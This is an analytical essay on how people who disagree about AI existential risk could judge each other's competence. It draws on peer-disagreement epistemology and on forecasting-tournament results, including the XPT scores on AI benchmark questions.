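# Independent evidence of competence in the AI risk dispute: which markers can be used, and how far they separate the two sides

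## Why would people who disagree about AI risk need independent evidence of competence?

Researchers, forecasters and technology executives disagree about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views on this risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), published by the institute, gives their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. The "concerned" group's estimate was 20%, about 170 times the "skeptical" group's estimate of 0.12%.

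The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI risk and eleven who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all domain experts, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Because the two groups had different kinds of competence, an onlooker could not have decided whom to believe by asking who was qualified.

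The two labels also fit the wider dispute. The concerned give AI-caused existential catastrophe a substantial probability this century, and the sceptics give it a very low one. Opinion varies within each camp, and many people fall between them. Someone who says 2%, for example, fits neither label well. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, gives no number but thinks AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The concerned differ so much among themselves that, measured in odds, Yampolskiy is much further from someone at 20% than that person is from the institute's sceptics.

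Some people who give these numbers mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Their time horizons differ too, according to an online chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. Still, the institute's two groups were estimating the same outcome by the same date, so loose definitions do not explain why their estimates differ by a factor of 170.

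### How each side can dismiss the other

A sceptic who hears Hinton's estimate of AI risk can reply that the true chance is tiny, so Hinton has badly misjudged it and is no guide to the subject. A concerned person can dismiss LeCun in the same way, by saying that the risk is substantial and that LeCun has badly underestimated it. Both replies assume the point at issue, and someone who argues like this could dismiss any number of dissenting experts without becoming less confident.

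In public, people tend to look for a fault in their opponents that seems separate from the disputed question. When Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, warned about superintelligence in September 2026, many commentators treated his post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Other critics object to how their opponents think. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who doubted speculative and futuristic predictions about AI's capabilities.

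The marketing charge concerns money, which both camps could investigate without settling anything about AI. But the charge has limited scope. Hinton left Google and said he did so because he was worried about what its AI systems might do, which is hard to read as salesmanship for Google. Clegg's complaint that predictions of very capable AI are idle speculation can't be checked in the same way, because whether they are is a large part of what the camps are arguing about.

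People who are concerned about AI risk also have grounds to doubt the other side's competence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. A concerned reader will conclude that sceptics have not read the safety literature. A sceptic can reply that people read it because they already find the danger plausible. The correlation fits both explanations, and anyone who tries to choose between them by judging the quality of the literature has to take a position on the question already in dispute.

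### Peers, and a bill for two

Philosophers have studied this problem in simpler settings. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) describes two friends at a restaurant who agree to tip 20% and each work out one share of the bill in their heads, rounded up to the dollar. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, a calculator showed each of them right equally often. Neither has drunk more wine or seems more tired than the other.

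The friend who got $43 should now be much less confident in that answer, and should not think it significantly more likely than $45. Hardly anyone disputes this. The two friends are epistemic peers, meaning that each is about as likely as the other to judge the question correctly. Conciliationism is the view that learning that a peer disagrees should move one's confidence towards theirs. Its opponents, whom Christensen calls Steadfast, typically accept the verdict in the restaurant case but allow people to keep their original confidence in many more cases than conciliationists do.

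The word "peer" has two senses. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) uses it for reliability. One person counts another as a peer about a claim if she thinks that, supposing they disagree about it, they are equally likely to be mistaken. Earlier writers used the word for people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equally intelligent, honest and thorough. A researcher concerned about AI risk and a sceptic could be equal in all these ways and still each expect the other to be wrong. Elga's sense is the useful one here because the question is which camp is more likely to be right. It also makes peerhood depend on the subject, since a person may be someone's peer about arithmetic but much less reliable than them about euthanasia.

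Elga argues that a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own, using a series of horse races as his example. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch each finish and say which horse won, without learning the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they differed. After a hundred disputed races, he would expect to have been right in about seventy and would conclude that he was the better judge. He would have learned this merely by comparing his verdicts with his friend's, which Elga calls absurd. Likewise, when two people argue about AI for years, neither can conclude from their disagreements alone, however many there are, that the other has made most of the mistakes.

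A diner could still dismiss the friend's answer by reasoning, "The answer is $43, so my friend must have slipped this time." Christensen's principle of Independence rules that out. It says that a person judging how much credit an opponent's belief about a claim deserves should not rely on the reasoning behind their own belief about that claim. Without some such rule, people could treat any disagreement as proof of the opponent's error, and a layman could dismiss large numbers of people he considers experts.

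Independence has critics, some of whom argue from track records, but it is less restrictive than it may seem, because it allows people to use facts about how each side reasoned. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, imagines a diner who knows that his friend is bad at sums with 7s in them, and the bill contains three 7s. The diner may take that into account, even though the figures on the bill are also the evidence he calculated from. But he may not redo the calculation in his head and judge his friend less reliable for getting a different answer.

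The method a person used can also count. In another of Christensen's cases, a diner has worked out the sum on paper, checked it, and repeated it several times on a reliable calculator before his friend announces a different figure. The diner may stay confident. Two people who were both that careful would almost never reach different answers, so something odd has happened, perhaps a joke or a lie, and the diner can rule out more of these explanations for himself than for his friend. This reasoning does little to support someone who feels certain about AI. Christensen points out that beliefs as secure as the checked sum are virtually never in dispute, and there is no comparably reliable way to calculate the probability of catastrophe by 2100.

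### Ann and Beth

The restaurant friends can easily respect Independence because, after setting the sum aside, they can still judge each other's competence by past results, schooling and sobriety. In Elga's best-known example, most of this evidence is unavailable.

Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. To judge how likely Beth is to be right, Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion. But they have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights figure prominently in a correct ethical theory. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions, so she does not count Beth as a peer on abortion, no matter how clever and honest she thinks Beth is.

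One objection is that Ann has no more right to assume her views on souls than her view on abortion, so it would be fairer to treat the whole cluster of questions as one big disagreement and set all of it aside. Elga replies that once Ann sets aside so much of her moral and political outlook, there is no longer any fact about what she thinks of Beth's judgment. He compares this to asking for someone's opinion of a film star, setting aside the belief that the Earth exists. Ann may rate Beth highly at mathematics or film criticism, but to use this she needs a view on whether such skills predict good ethical reasoning, and that view is part of the outlook she has set aside.

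Christensen thinks some independent basis for judging an opponent probably remains, since Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments. He thinks this basis narrows gradually as the dispute widens, and that the pressure to change one's mind weakens with it. He favours a rule under which people revise their beliefs to the extent that they have good independent reasons to think the opponent is equally well informed and equally likely to have reasoned correctly. He rejects a stricter rule, under which people revise unless they have independent reasons to think themselves better placed. Under that rule, anyone who disputed enough of a person's beliefs could leave that person without any such reasons, and so force them to give up almost all their beliefs. Christensen's example is a man in a tinfoil hat who announces that nearly everyone else is deluded.

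Christensen's rule has an odd consequence, which Vavova accepts in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014). She compares three opponents on abortion. One agrees with you on every other moral question, another disagrees on many, and the third is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees on all of them. The opponent who shares most of your views should trouble you most, because you have the best grounds for thinking her reliable. Wide disagreement therefore protects a belief without showing that its holder judges better than the opponent, since the two lack the common ground they would need to compare their judgment.

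The AI risk dispute, like Ann and Beth's, is a cluster of related disagreements. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.12% will usually also differ on how fast AI will improve, whether very capable systems would escape human control, and how much abstract arguments about machines nobody has built count as evidence. If each judges the other less reliable because of their answers to these other questions, both can keep their original numbers without openly breaking any conciliatory rule. If they set the whole cluster aside, they may have too little left to judge how reliable the other is. In either case, the mere fact that intelligent people disagree gives both camps less reason to revise their estimates than one might have hoped.

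The AI risk dispute is only partly like the abortion dispute, however. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and traces their differences mainly to causal models, forecasts and ideas of intelligence and control, with moral conflict playing a smaller part. Being mostly factual does not by itself make these disagreements independent of one another, and Elga expressly allows for factual disputes as entangled as the one over abortion. But some predictions about what AI systems will do by a given year can turn out plainly true or false, whereas there will never be an official answer to whether rights belong in ethical theory.

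The camps are also closer than their headline estimates make them look. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reported that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. People who agree on that, and who would score an ordinary forecast the same way, have more basis for judging each other than Ann and Beth do. Elga himself says that when a disagreement is less deep, the two parties may well have to count each other as peers or nearly so, and give each other's views significant weight.

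### Four candidate markers

The two sides therefore need evidence about each other that they can still use after setting aside the cluster of issues they disagree about. An independent marker is evidence of someone's competence that both sides can assess without assuming an answer to the disputed question.

Four kinds of evidence are the most natural candidates. A forecasting record shows how closely a person's past predictions matched events, and superforecasters have the best documented records. Past predictions about deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data) show who foresaw the results of scaling, which means improving AI models by training them with more computing power, data and parameters. Publications and professional standing show how other specialists judge a person's work. The ability to state the opposing view well enough that judges think the speaker holds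 it shows whether a person understands what they reject.

The concerned and the sceptics can both look up a superforecaster's scores or a researcher's publications and agree on what they find. But they may still disagree about whether accuracy about next year's elections, or a long list of papers on neural networks, makes someone a better judge of extinction risk, for the same reasons that they disagree about AI. Elga's remark about film criticism still applies, because Ann and Beth could agree on Beth's taste in films too.

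## When is a marker of competence independent, and when is it informative?

A marker can be independent of a dispute and have no bearing on it, like Beth's taste in films. How much a marker helps depends on two other quantities. Validity, written r, is the correlation between scores on the marker and good judgment on the disputed question. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly. The gap, written d, is the distance between the two camps' average scores, in standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.)

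### What a gap in scores is worth

Suppose the concerned score higher than the sceptics on some marker, and someone wants to know how much better their judgment is likely to be. Within one camp, if the relation is linear, a person who scores one standard deviation above a colleague will on average be r standard deviations more competent. In those units, expected competence is a + r × score, where a is a constant. If the same line holds in both camps, each camp's average competence is a plus r times its average score. Subtracting one from the other removes a and leaves:

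expected difference in competence = r × d

For example, if r = 0.3 and d = 0.18, their product is 0.054, so the two camps would differ in competence by about 0.05 of a standard deviation. If competence follows a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring camp would be a better judge than a random member of the other camp about 51.5% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

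A marker is useless if either d or r is close to zero. Being sober matters a great deal to good judgment, but the camps are presumably equally sober, so d is close to zero. The camps might differ sharply in how many of their members live in the San Francisco Bay Area, but nobody thinks living there improves a person's forecasts, so r is close to zero.

Nobody can measure r directly for AI risk, because nobody has been proved right or wrong about a catastrophe by 2100. Researchers can only measure it on other questions and guess how much carries over. But since r cannot exceed 1, the difference in competence cannot exceed d. If d is 0.18, even someone who considers the marker a perfect measure of judgment should expect a random member of the higher-scoring camp to have better judgment than a random member of the other camp only about 55% of the time. So when d is small, the camps can agree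 that the marker shows little difference in competence between them, even if they disagree about how valid it is.

When the gap is large, researchers should first check whether it came from how the participants were selected. The superforecasters and domain experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project would have had very different tournament records, but only because of whom the institute invited. To estimate d for the camps at large, researchers need people they did not select for their scores.

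The formula also assumes that the relation is linear. Mathematical training might improve someone's judgment of AI only until they can follow a technical paper, in which case a gap between two highly trained groups would mean little. Another assumption is that the relation is the same in both camps. Publication counts might track judgment fairly well among academics and hardly at all among company researchers who seldom publish.

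The remaining assumption is that two people with the same score are equally competent on average, whichever camp they are in. If that is false, the expected difference becomes r × d + b, where b is the average difference in competence between people in opposite camps with equal scores. Each camp will be tempted to set b in its own favour because it thinks the other is wrong about AI risk. That would violate independence, so b has to stay at zero until someone produces separate evidence for it, such as another marker on which the camps differ.

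### Degrees of independence

Some evidence of competence hardly depends on which side of the dispute is right. For example, a forecaster might have predicted whether any AI model would score above 90% on a particular benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by the end of a given year. Once the organisers publish the scores, someone who thinks extinction nearly certain and someone who thinks it absurd can check the forecast against the same number.

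Praise such as "she asks the right questions" is at the other extreme. A concerned person who admires a researcher for asking whether an AI system would resist being switched off has already decided that the question is worth asking, while a sceptic may think she has wasted her time on it.

Even when both sides accept the answer to every forecasting question, their dispute about AI risk can affect which questions they count as evidence of competence. Suppose two forecasters answer the same twenty questions, ten about benchmark scores and ten about accidents and misuse. The concerned forecaster gets eight of the benchmark questions and four of the others right, while the sceptic gets four of the benchmark questions and eight of the others right. Both get twelve right in total. But a concerned reader may say that only the benchmark questions show an understanding of AI, and a sceptical reader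 may say that only the questions about harm bear on risk. Each reader would then judge the forecaster on their own side to be more competent.

The two sides can prevent this by fixing the list before they know the results, or by having someone draw questions at random from a large pool. Both remedies follow the rule that people may use facts about how someone reasoned but may not rely on the reasoning itself. In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, Christensen (2018) suggests checking whether someone has kept to the rule by asking if they could have made the same assessment before seeing the problem. This suggests a similar test for markers, which is whether both sides would have accepted the marker before they knew who would do well on it.

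People cannot avoid Independence by thinking up a new argument either. Christensen considers the suggestion that they need to set aside only the reasoning that first led to their belief. He replies with the case of a pilot whose altimeter reading suggests she is short of oxygen. She has reason to distrust any fuel calculation she might do, including ones she has not started. In long-running controversies, people often hear of the disagreement before they study the subject, so it casts doubt on any reasoning they do afterwards.

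It is harder to say how much the camps must set aside. Christensen thinks it unlikely that we can draw a neat boundary around the relevant evidence in disputes over big issues, such as those in economics and philosophy. He is inclined to set aside all the direct support for the disputed claim, but he isn't confident that this will work. He also notes that one piece of evidence can play two roles. A benchmark result may bear on how dangerous AI is, and it also shows whose forecast was right. The camps can use it to score the forecasters while setting aside what it implies about danger.

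The more independent a marker is, the less informative it tends to be about AI risk. Both camps would accept an election result, but it is unclear how far skill at predicting elections extends to predicting extinction. Whether AI systems will try to deceive the people who run them is much closer to the subject, and for that reason the camps are likely to disagree about what counts as trying.

### Goldman's novice

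The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied an easier version of this problem, in which a layperson has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials
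4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases
5. their past track records

Unlike Goldman's layperson, who has no view of the matter yet, the concerned and the sceptics have to set their existing views aside, so they can't use much of this list.

Most of the arguments cannot serve as independent evidence of competence, because weighing an argument about AI risk means using the reasoning in dispute. Goldman does allow for indirect evidence from debates, since a listener who cannot follow the technical points may still notice that one expert answers each objection while the other changes the subject. Both camps could observe that, but it is probably a weak sign of competence here, because many people argue well for a living without being good forecasters.

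Agreement among experts is only partly usable as a marker. Goldman points out that extra supporters add no weight if they would have repeated their leader's opinion whether or not it was true, so a guru and a thousand such followers count as one opinion. The two sides must also first agree on whom to count. Machine learning researchers, AI safety researchers and superforecasters are all plausible choices, but anyone who prefers one group because its members "understand the danger" has already taken a side in the dispute.

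Credentials and financial interests can still be used as markers because they are public facts. Both camps can check a person's credentials, though whether credentials are a valid sign of competence remains open. They can also find out who holds shares in an AI company, although a shareholder may still be right. Accusations of bias are less useful when the accuser's only evidence is the opinion itself, as when a sceptic says that the concerned have read too much science fiction or a concerned person says that sceptics are in denial.

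Track records hold up best, and Goldman thinks they may be the novice's best evidence in general. A layperson who cannot check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. Nobody can yet check a prediction of catastrophe by 2100 this way, so the track record has to come from other questions, and it has to be long enough to distinguish skill from luck.

### How long a record has to be

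Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities they gave and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 on that question if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is:

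p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No one can reduce p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The penalty for a bad forecast is (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p.

On a single question, luck can affect the score far more than that penalty does. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22, so the better forecaster leads by only 0.01 on average. But there is a 30% chance that the event doesn't happen, in which case the worse forecaster wins by 0.13.

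A standard calculation shows how many questions it takes to see through the luck. Let g be the true average difference between two forecasters' scores, and let s be the standard deviation of that difference from one question to the next. Over n questions, the observed average difference has a typical error of s/√n. Researchers commonly use a test that would report a difference only 5% of the time if there were none, which requires the observed average to be at least 1.96 of these errors away from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference has to be another 0.84 errors beyond the threshold, making 2.8 in all. Setting g equal to 2.8 × s/√n gives:

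n ≈ (2.8 × s / g)²

With s = 0.3 and g = 0.05, the test needs about 280 questions. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many. With only thirty questions, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 or more, and 0.15 is the gap between someone who always says 50% and a forecaster with an excellent score of 0.10. So if a short record shows no significant difference between two people, that is little reason to think they are equally good.

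These questions have to be independent, but questions about AI often are not. If a forecaster predicts that models will fail twenty benchmarks by December, one unexpected advance could make all twenty forecasts wrong. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of even 0.05, 280 questions carry only as much information as about 19 independent ones.

Researchers would need about 480 people in each camp to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.18 standard deviations. With eleven in each camp, as in the institute's 2023 project, the gap would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Short tests make a gap harder to detect, because luck spreads out the scores within each camp without moving the averages further apart, so both r and d look smaller than they are.

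The Brier score also barely distinguishes between low probabilities, where many sceptics' estimates of AI risk lie. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the sum of squared errors, and a forecast of 0.12% adds about 0.000001. Someone's scores on hundreds of ordinary questions would hardly show whether they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

### When the record is your own opinion

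All this assumes that Independence is sound. Some critics would only amend it. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives new counterexamples and then defends a revised version. Kurtulmuş (2021) proposes an exception that bears directly on track records. *Peer Disagreement and the Independence Principle* argues that the right response to a peer depends partly on why one considers them a peer, and that one may violate Independence if the only way to establish that they are a peer is through track-record judgments "from the ground level".

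A researcher concerned about AI risk might have read a sceptic's papers for years and consider him a peer because she has usually found his conclusions correct. There are no known answers against which to check either of them. Now he says that AI risk is negligible, which she thinks is plainly wrong. Her respect for him came entirely from her own judgments of his conclusions, so it seems arbitrary to count the earlier judgments and exclude this one.

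This is a reasonable point about her situation, but it does not apply when something other than her own opinion can settle who was right. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, describes two copy-editors at a magazine whose style guide usually allows only one correct way to edit a text. They can learn that they have similar records without taking each other's word for it. Forecasts with published outcomes work the same way. The researcher's private tally of the sceptic's good and bad papers is not an independent marker, because the sceptic could keep his own tally of her papers and come out ahead in it.

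Repeated disagreement can sometimes count against an opponent without violating Independence. Christensen imagines a meteorology student who finds that a stranger disagrees with him about two dozen largely unrelated claims. Two competent people would hardly ever disagree that much, so one of them is probably very unreliable, and the student may already have good grounds for thinking it isn't him. Christensen models this with almanacs, of which 99% are right 98% of the time and 1% are right only 1% of the time. One disagreement between two almanacs shows little, but after seventeen in a row, one of them is almost certainly one of the unreliable ones. An owner who had good reason to trust his publisher can then trust his own copy again.

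The camps in the AI dispute cannot make much use of this. Their disagreements depend on each other so heavily that twenty of them may amount to only two or three independent ones. Each camp would also need independent reasons to be confident that it is not the unreliable one.

Kurtulmuş also allows people to violate Independence when they trust their reasons for the disputed belief more than their reasons for considering someone a peer. A concerned person might well be more confident in the argument that AI is dangerous than in the use of a forecasting tournament to identify good judges of that danger. Part of this needs no exception to Independence, because Christensen's version of conciliationism already requires only a small change of mind when the evidence that someone is a peer is weak. A low r has the same effect in the calculation above.

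But being very sure of an argument doesn't justify ignoring evidence that you may have reasoned badly. Christensen describes someone who works out that 2.5 × (9 − 3) is 15, then learns that he has taken a drug that makes people get such sums wrong 80% of the time while feeling clear-headed. His confidence in 15 should fall to about 20%, even though his reasons for it are as strong as reasons can be. Nobody has evidence that good against either camp in the AI risk dispute, but feeling sure that you understand AI risk doesn't rebut whatever evidence there is.

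### Trick questions

In a 2012 paper in *Thought*, Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving challenged Independence with cases in which one person seems to have spotted a trap. In one case, as Christensen retells it, two equally able friends take a multiple-choice test that sometimes includes decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. On a problem about dice, one of them is drawn to answer C, then notices that C counts the 2 twice, and chooses A. His friend chooses C. He can surely conclude that she fell for the decoy. Arsenault and Irving say that he may use his own reasoning about the dice to reach this conclusion, because that reasoning explains her mistake.

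Christensen replies that he has a better reason. He seemed to discover a decoy, and his friend chose the answer he had rejected. People in that position are usually right, and he could have said so before he saw the problem.

Christensen changes the test to find out which reason lets the man dismiss his friend's answer. It now contains as many double decoys as decoys, a double decoy being a correct answer that looks like a decoy. In the past, when one friend thought he had avoided a decoy and the other chose that answer, each was right equally often. His reasoning about the dice and his explanation of her error are the same as before, but he can no longer dismiss her answer, because the record of people who thought they had spotted a trap has changed.

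Once he has independent grounds for trusting his answer, he can explain her error by saying that she counted the 2 twice. Christensen's point is that he cannot use this alleged mistake as his reason for deciding that she went wrong.

Both camps in the AI dispute have explanations of this kind. Some concerned people think that sceptics treat a very capable AI system as just another tool, which seems sensible until one considers a system with its own goals. Some sceptics think that the concerned have been taken in by a clever argument with a weak step. Christensen describes a closely similar case, in which two friends disagree about a calculation and each points to the exact step where the other forgot to carry a 1. The friends have been right equally often in such disagreements, so neither can dismiss the other, however precise the diagnosis. To have grounds for dismissing the other camp,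 one camp would have to show that events have usually proved its members right when they thought they had spotted a common mistake about AI.

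## Do forecasting tournaments favour the concerned or the sceptics?

A side can show that its members' forecasts are usually right only if some of those forecasts have already resolved. The best source of such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), because the same people forecast both ordinary near-term events and human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, some on AI and others on biological, nuclear or climate threats or on existential risk in general.

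### How the tournament worked

The participants went through four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first submitted forecasts alone and then joined online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Later the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.

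The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they mostly paid for other things. Scott Alexander's 2023 review of the tournament on Astral Codex Ten lists rewards for persuasive arguments, for correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other participants would say (intersubjective accuracy). The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and also asked about catastrophes, meaning events that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

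The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The superforecasters' median for an AI-caused catastrophe by the same date was 2.13%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

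### The 38 questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These 38 concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate on them. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th on a bell curve.

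The difference was not statistically significant, but a tournament of this size could have missed a fairly large one. With 89 people in one group and 80 in the other, the test described earlier has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 0.43 standard deviations. If those two groups had scored 0.18 standard deviations apart, the true gap could plausibly have been anything from 0.48 in favour of the higher-scoring group to 0.12 in favour of the other. But 0.18 probably overstates the typical difference, because chance alone will produce some gap between the best and worst of several groups.

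Both superforecasters and experts beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

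This makes the scores a poor guide to judgment about AI risk. They separate people who know roughly how the world works from people who don't, and both camps include many people who do. An expert or superforecaster who scored well may have done little more than extrapolate past trends. Extrapolation doesn't help predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because that depends on whether the future will depart from past experience, and extrapolation assumes it won't.

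Accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than inaccurate ones, and this result bears more directly on the dispute between the concerned and the sceptics. The institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

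With 169 participants, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction. If the true correlation were at the edge of that range, and accuracy and worry each follow a bell curve on some suitable scale, the most worried quarter would differ from the least worried quarter by about 0.38 standard deviations in accuracy. Multiplying by a validity of 0.3, as in the earlier example, gives an expected difference in competence of about 0.11. A random member of the more accurate quarter would then be a better judge of AI risk than a random member of the other quarter about 53% of the time. So even a correlation too small for the tournament to detect reliably would give neither side much reason to defer to the other.

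Noise in the risk estimates could also have hidden a relationship. A reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. If tournament participants' answers depended that much on wording, they would be a bad measure of what they believed. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it, and an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter when the medians are 3% and 0.38%.

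### Four surprises about AI

Accuracy was nearly equal over the 38 questions as a whole, but clearly different on those about AI. Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition-style mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). AI models scored much higher on all three than participants had expected. A fourth question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

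The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

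The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. If we treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is far better. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

A lead of about 0.24 on four questions is large, but spread over all 38 it changes the average by only about 0.025. The two groups could therefore differ this much on AI and still finish almost level, so the overall tie isn't proof that they understood AI equally well.

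How much the four outcomes count for depends on how closely they are linked. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

On that assumption, the experts gave all four outcomes together a probability of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. Someone who began undecided about which group better understood the pace of AI progress would end up more than 98% confident that it was the experts.

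But the four outcomes were hardly independent, because all are about AI systems answering written questions, and faster progress in language models would have made each more likely. Suppose each group gave its own probability f to rapid progress. Suppose both also agreed that none of the four results could happen without rapid progress, and agreed on how likely each would be with it. A group's probability for the MATH result is then f × a, where a is the agreed chance of that result given rapid progress. When we divide the experts' figure by the superforecasters', a cancels and leaves the ratio of their two values of f. The agreed chances also cancel for each of the other three results and for all four together, leaving the same ratio. In this model, four correct forecasts are therefore no stronger evidence than one.

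The model predicts that all four ratios will be equal. They differ, but are fairly close together, with a typical value of 2.8. The true combined ratio is probably between 3 and 65, and the lower end is more plausible because the same few advances in language models could account for most of what happened. A combined ratio of about 3 would raise an undecided person's confidence in the experts from 50% to 75%.

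On the climate questions, the experts again expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, but this time they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

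If the record is supposed to show who understands AI, the AI questions should count most. Anyone who uses the climate result against the AI experts has to explain why errors about hydrogen by specialists in other subjects should count against people who forecast AI benchmarks. A sceptic could still conclude that experts expect more from technology in their own field, and that AI was the field where this expectation proved right. Two fields are too few to tell insight from a general habit of optimism.

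### Why experts against superforecasters is the wrong contrast

Even a ratio of 65 would favour experts over superforecasters, and neither group is a camp in the AI risk dispute. The median AI expert's 3% falls in the range where neither label fits well, far below the 20% that the concerned group gave in the institute's 2023 project, although the two figures are for slightly different disasters. The superforecasters were not all sceptics either. A member of the institute's team explained in the discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* that, in the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, while the lowest answer was zero.

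Comparing the camps means sorting participants by what they believe about AI risk, whatever their profession. The near-zero correlations do that, but they use accuracy on all 38 questions. Some of the concerned may have done better on AI and worse on climate or bioweapons, which an overall score would hide. The correlation between estimates of AI risk and accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more useful, but there are so few of those questions, and their answers are so closely linked, that it would still depend heavily on luck.

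Even more careful scoring can't show which of two people is the better forecaster when their forecasts are nearly the same. The working paper on the tournament reports "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI risk, according to a reader who quoted it under the institute's announcement. The published version by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues similarly reports that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run.

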